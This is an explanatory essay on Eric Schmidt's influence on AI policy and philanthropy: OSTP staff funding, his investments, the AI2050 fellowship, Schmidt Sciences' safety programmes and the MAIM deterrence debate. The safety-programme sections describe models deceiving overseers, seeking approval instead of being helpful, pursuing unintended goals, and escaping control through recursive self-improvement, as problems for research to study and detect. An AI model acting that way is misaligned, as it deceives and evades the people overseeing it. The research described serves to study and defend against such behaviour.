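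In March 2022 Politico reported that more than a dozen OSTP employees had been associates of Schmidt, and that his charity had indirectly paid two of them. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*, the office had tried to arrange for Schmidt's foundation to pay some staff under then-director Eric Lander, and its former general counsel said this had raised significant ethical concerns. Lander had served with Schmidt on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. He had resigned over allegations of workplace misconduct before the story appeared.

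One of the two employees was Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Biden. An OSTP official wrote in an August 2021 email that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source for Marc". Aidinoff's Day One fellowship ended after six weeks, when he became OSTP's acting chief of staff. Politico reported in a December 2022 follow-up that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials across the administration.

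The following month Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who was examining the use of borrowed staff, wrote to Lander's successor, Arati Prabhakar. Grassley (2023) noted that such assignments should serve a "sound public purpose" under guidance from the federal Office of Personnel Management, and argued that serving a company's shareholders doesn't count. He was worried that Schmidt, who had large technology investments, was paying people who worked on technology policy. He asked for the names and duties of everyone at OSTP on such assignments, their agreements with the office, its communications with Schmidt Futures, and an account of how it checked for conflicts of interest. OSTP does not seem to have published a reply.

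Schmidt Futures had answered the first report on the day it appeared. Its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) said that OSTP was "chronically underfunded" and that the government had used pooled philanthropic money to staff agencies for more than 25 years. It also said that Schmidt Futures was one of 20 contributors to the fund, that a neutral body distributed the money, and that OSTP, not the contributors, made every decision about hiring and policy. The statement added that the report contained no example of a decision made by Schmidt Futures staff.

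The last point is strong, and none of the later reports seems to have produced such an example either. But the email ties a particular donor to a particular man, which makes the pool look less neutral than the statement suggests. It doesn't show that Schmidt Futures chose him, and officials may well have gone looking for the money. According to Politico, some White House officials treated the Federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable.

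This defence is also in tension with the Schmidts' own reasoning. They back people because they believe the right people change what institutions do. If they are right, paying for two dozen officials will probably affect policy, even if nobody at Schmidt Futures gives an instruction. The effect may be good, and an understaffed science office serves nobody, but Congress could avoid the question of private influence by funding the office properly.

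### Schmidt's own investments

When Schmidt chaired the NSCAI, he was a large investor in the industry it studied. In 2022 he still held about $5.3 billion of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company. He had invested in Abacus.AI and chaired the board of SandboxAQ, which had split off from Alphabet. He also sat on the board of Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military and had won a $1.5 million Air Force contract. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which sued the commission for its records, told Northrop that federal AI policy should not rest so much with one person "who has a vested interest".

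A spokesperson for Schmidt told Northrop that Schmidt's charitable work was non-partisan and complied with all legal and ethical requirements. SCSP's spokesperson said the commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies and would recuse themselves if they saw a conflict of interest. Northrop found no evidence that any company in Schmidt's portfolio had received special treatment.

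Recusal works well when an adviser might steer a contract to a particular firm, but it does little about advice that helps a whole industry. Much of Schmidt's advice would do that: more federal money for AI, faster military adoption and less attention to antitrust. He told Axios in 2022 that antitrust was a domestic matter and that "the real issue is we need to compete against China and win". Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist who belonged to the China Strategy Group, thinks Schmidt's motive is entirely patriotic. Rieschel may be right, but even a sincere adviser can overlook the drawbacks of a policy that makes him richer.

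In 2021 Schmidt put tens of millions of dollars into Anthropic, then worth $461 million, and he now owns about 1% of it, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake* (2026). At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that share is worth nearly $10 billion, enough to fund AI2050 at its average annual spending for more than 380 years. Some investors expected Anthropic's stock market debut to value it at $2 trillion, which would make the share worth about $20 billion. Schmidt has also invested in the AI companies Mistral, Reflection AI and World Labs. He and Anthropic declined to comment on the stake, and Bloomberg could not establish whether he had sold any of it.

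## How did safety and social concerns enter the programme?

Schmidt Futures launched AI2050 in February 2022, with Eric and Wendy Schmidt committing $125 million over five years. Eric Schmidt co-chairs the fellowship with James Manyika, a Google executive who had advised Schmidt Futures without pay since 2019. The idea came partly from *The Age of AI*, a 2021 book by Schmidt, Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher about how AI may change knowledge, politics and people's sense of what makes them human. Schmidt Futures also credited a forthcoming issue of *Daedalus* that Manyika was editing. That issue included Schmidt's essay on competition with China, so the fellowship and the case for outcompeting China developed at the same time.

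At the launch of AI2050, Schmidt talked mostly about unintended consequences. He said that in the early days of social media, nobody thought the platforms would be used to disrupt elections. Three years later, when his charity announced its first programme devoted to AI safety, he warned that AI systems might "act in ways that contradict human values and interests". Although his emphasis had changed, AI2050 had covered both concerns early on.

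### A question that assumes success

AI2050 asks researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial, and then to work out which problems people must have solved to get there. Working backwards from success brings in conditions that an engineer might miss, because a perfectly obedient AI system could still put millions of people out of work, or make a few companies very rich while poor countries gain nothing.

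However, a question about solved problems draws attention away from things people should decline to build. The ozone layer is recovering largely because countries agreed to stop making certain chemicals, and a good 2050 might likewise result partly from decisions not to build some AI systems. Planners sometimes take the opposite approach in a "pre-mortem", where they imagine that a project has failed and explain why. If asked how AI had gone wrong by 2050, the same experts would probably have ranked loss of control and war much higher.

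Their answers became the hard problems list, which guides the awards. Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* sorts ten problems into four groups.

| Group | No. | What people will have solved by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 1 | The scientific limits that hold back more powerful AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| | 2 | Failures of safety, security and reliability that harm people or erode trust |
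| | 3 | Control of increasingly powerful AI, and its alignment with human goals |
| Impact | 4 | Using AI on great challenges, such as disease and climate change |
| | 5 | Economic disruption, including the future of work |
| | 6 | Access to AI, and a say in it, for people and countries that don't develop it |
| Responsibility | 7 | Responsible research and use across different cultures and industries |
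| | 8 | Misuse, competition and cooperation between countries and companies |
| Co-evolution | 9 | Helping governments, schools and other institutions keep up |
| | 10 | What it means to be human once AI has removed economic pressures |

AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Under the first problem, Manyika treats it as one of AI's "beneficial and exciting possibilities", so AI2050 exists partly to make AI more powerful. The second and third problems are about safety, but all three belong to a group whose stated purpose is more capable and general AI that is also safe and trusted. The third covers the most serious technical risks, including systems that rewrite themselves or whose goals drift from what their designers intended.

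Under the eighth problem, Manyika lists autonomous weapons, verifiable treaties, the danger of countries or companies racing "at the expense of safety", and "stably governing the emergence of AGI", which assumes that AGI will emerge. A treaty could in principle forbid a dangerous system, so the list leaves some room for deciding not to build some systems, but it has no separate problem about when to stop.

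It would be hard to tell whether anyone had solved these problems. Manyika's use of "solve" includes making dramatic advances, or enough progress to stay well ahead of new difficulties. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) considered whether the ten are "wicked problems", which are so tangled that they have no final solution. They concluded that researchers could hope for partial solutions by making the questions more precise. Schmidt Futures had promised to update the list often, but the published version dates from June 2023.

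### Who gets the awards

Schmidt Sciences chooses AI2050 fellows through a closed nominations process, so people cannot apply. It selects senior fellows for their past contributions and early-career fellows from postdocs and academics without tenure. An early-career fellow in the 2024 cohort could receive up to $300,000 over two years.

The first five fellows were all well-known professors. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who has long warned about losing control of AI, was to study a form of programming that could make systems easier to understand and make it possible to prove they are safe. Percy Liang of Stanford was studying and improving foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The other three were an economist, a roboticist and a philosopher. Existing institutions had already recognised these people, so the case for early support applies much better to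 the younger fellows who came later.

The closed process also makes conflicts of interest harder to check. Fei-Fei Li, a senior fellow in one of the first two cohorts, co-founded World Labs, in which Schmidt has invested. She is one of the most eminent researchers in the field, which is enough to explain her selection, but outsiders can't see whom the nominators passed over or how Schmidt Sciences handles such overlaps.

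Schmidt Sciences' six senior and 22 early-career fellows for 2026 will share up to $16 million over three years (Kohlhaas, 2026, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*). Some of them work directly on safety. Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon is developing ways to steer robots whose general-purpose "brains" behave unpredictably, and to get them to ask for help. Francis Bach of the French institute Inria will build an outside audit of AI systems, to judge when the evidence supports an action and when the system should defer to someone else. By contrast, ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reports that Bernhard Schölkopf wants to build AI that learns by acting and experimenting. That is mainly work on capabilities, though a system that understands causes might also be more reliable.

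The awards seem to be smaller than the commitment suggests. Schmidt Sciences (2024) promised up to $12 million to 25 fellows that year, and The American Bazaar reported $18 million for the 2025 cohort of 28. With the 2026 cohort, the total is at most $46 million over three rounds, or about $15 million a round, compared with a planned average of $25 million a year. AI2050 would have had to spend $79 million on its first 46 fellows and all its other activities to use up the rest. It gives fellows extra money for joint projects and computing, but it may well reach February 2027 with some of the commitment unspent.

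### Money set aside for safety

Schmidt Sciences started a separate programme, AI Safety Science, in February 2025. It gave $10 million to 27 projects, about $370,000 each, mostly for better ways to test large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The grantees had widely differing views on AI and included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who fears catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, best known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI's abilities. According to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, offered computing power and OpenAI offered access to its models. Academics need that access, but it lets the company set the terms on which they study its product.

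Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, said that philanthropists, companies and governments were all underfunding safety research. The Schmidts' own spending fits his description, since their commitment to the AI in Science fellowships was nearly 15 times as large as this first round of safety grants.

The next calls for proposals allowed for much larger grants. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences invited bids of up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million, for its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. A single award of $5 million would equal half of the entire 2025 round. The programme has three aims:

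- explain and forecast why models that behaved well in training pursue the wrong goals in new situations
- develop tests that predict how a model will behave in real use, and training methods that change what it has learned as well as what it says
- find ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them, and to manage the risks when many AI systems interact

In the accompanying research agenda, Schmidt Sciences wrote that "frontier AI development resembles alchemy more than a mature science," because researchers add data and computing power and hope that good behaviour will follow. It judged current alignment techniques insufficient, since many of them change a model's behaviour only on the surface. For example, a model rewarded for being helpful may instead learn to seek the user's approval, a difference that shows only when the user is wrong about something.

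A smaller pilot on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offered $300,000 to $1 million per project. It targeted deception, which Schmidt Sciences defined as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. Applicants had to aim for tools that outperform methods with no access to a model's internals. The wider programme also includes a contest between red and blue teams. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* explains that the blue teams will have to uncover deceptive behaviour they don't know about in advance, which is a tougher test than the Schmidts' talent programmes have faced. If the pilot goes well, it may lead to a much larger investment.

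Both calls closed in May 2026, with decisions due that summer, but Schmidt Sciences does not seem to have published a total budget or a list of winners for either. It also ran a joint call with Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and others, with awards of up to $1 million, on the risks from interactions between AI agents with different owners. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applicants must show why companies are unlikely to solve their problem unaided, which is sensible for a donor whose budget is tiny next to the industry's. The joint call also excludes lobbying and research focused on advocating particular laws. The interpretability pilot bars lobbying too, so neither could fund a campaign to prohibit superintelligence.

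Schmidt Sciences funds research on AI's social effects through a separate, smaller programme called AI at Work. It awarded just over $3 million to 19 studies of how AI affects productivity, pay and careers (Schmidt Sciences, 2026).

Adding AI2050's $125 million to the $10 million for AI Safety Science would badly overstate the Schmidts' spending on AI safety, because much of AI2050 pays for medicine, economics or more capable AI. Schmidt Sciences publishes no breakdown by problem, and one would be hard to make from the project descriptions. For example, Daniel Fried, a 2026 fellow, is studying how AI agents can check each other's commitments, which would make teams of agents both safer and more useful.

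The two programmes are also easy to confuse. AI2050's home page lists the $10 million award under "AI2050 News", although Mahesh's slides presented trustworthy AI and AI2050 as separate programmes. Joint funds also make it hard to tell how much the Schmidts have given. Schmidt Sciences belongs to the coalition behind the Alignment Project, a British-led fund. According to UK AISI, the government institute that runs it, the fund has made 60 grants and has £27 million in total support. Most of that money presumably came from other members. A safe estimate is that the Schmidts have put at least $10 million into dedicated safety research, and probably a good deal more since the 2026 calls.

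### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt has also proposed a way for governments to handle the most dangerous AI, writing in his own name and not for his charity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what would happen if a country tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

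In 2024 a US congressional commission had proposed a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The three men thought this would backfire. As Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reported, they argued that such a project assumes that rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" when they would really try to stop it. They called the situation they expected instead Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The reasoning has five steps:

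1. A country that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelm every rival, and might even be able to disable their nuclear forces.
2. If that country lost control of its superintelligence, everyone would be in danger.
3. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait for it to succeed.
4. They could do so, because advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and most AI companies have weak security.
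5. Since every government knows this, each holds back from a bid for dominance.

Sabotage would start with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes. Schmidt and his co-authors did not think a voluntary moratorium would hold, because a country has little reason to stop unless it can catch and block a rival that cheats. Their strategy has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists) and national competitiveness.

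Critics doubted that governments would know when to attack. The paper's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a country can move towards the line without clearly crossing it. MIRI also found the plan circular, because countries are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when the threat applies.

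Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that deterrence can work without exact red lines. They noted that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never specified exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. They expect recursive AI self-improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give spies time to notice and governments time to act. Inspections could then develop out of ordinary espionage. This answers the charge of circularity fairly well. The reply about speed is weaker because it depends on a forecast about a process that nobody has observed.

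The nuclear comparison caused some confusion. Wildeford objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective, including clear red lines and a way to tell who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that their scheme is closer to bombing a weapons programme before it finishes than to retaliating afterwards. Such an attack can stop a project even if the victim never learns who did it.

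Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raised a harder problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their essay. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals destroy it. If a government thinks sabotage has a 90% chance of succeeding, carrying on still gives it a 10% chance of getting superintelligence, while stopping gives it none. Carrying on therefore looks better as long as the lost project is the only penalty, so rivals must threaten something worse to deter that government.

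Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its defiance would justify stronger measures. But stronger measures bring back the risk of war. MIRI expects sabotage alone to cause only delays, since developers can restore a saved copy of a model and carry on. It notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

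The paper makes a better case against a crash programme than for a stable alternative. A country's rivals would have strong reasons to interfere with such a programme whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and delay is useful if governments use the time to negotiate. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering huge numbers of them in data centres, which inspectors could monitor more easily. But a limit that early would also block much of the progress that AI2050's first problem calls for.

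### Can Schmidt want both safety and victory?

Manyika's eighth problem warns against races that sacrifice safety, while Schmidt, his co-chair, has published an essay on how the United States can win an AI race. The best defence of Schmidt is that these are different races. He wants his country to lead in chips, electricity and the everyday use of AI, and it could do this without trying to monopolise superintelligence. The United States competed with the Soviet Union for decades and still signed arms control treaties with it. A country that is ahead also has more to offer in negotiations and more room to delay a release for further testing.

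AI2050 supports this defence, since anyone who wanted a national advantage would design the programme differently. By the end of 2024 it had fellows in seven countries, and it publishes the work it funds, so a Chinese laboratory can use the results as freely as an American one.

The opposing case is that the two races can't be separated, because more chips and electricity, and better general-purpose models, help a country's economy and also bring an intelligence recursion closer. With an American lead of about six months, a six-month pause for safety would use it up. Deterrence also requires each side to leave its projects open to sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge when they advise against protecting them in ways that look like escalation. But a country determined to stay ahead will want to protect its projects as well as it can.

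Schmidt's support for open American models conflicts more directly with his safety concerns. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, warned that the spread of AI with expert skills in hacking or virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Developers could reconcile the two positions for now by holding back the most dangerous models and releasing the rest, but this will become harder as open models grow more capable.

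On balance, Schmidt's positions are compatible in principle but hard to combine in practice. By the logic of his paper, the United States should stop short of an intelligence recursion even while it is winning, because China would otherwise have good reason to attack. Yet Hendrycks and Khoja report that most of the leading AI companies are planning for one. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that with AI helping to build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Schmidt has a large stake in Anthropic.
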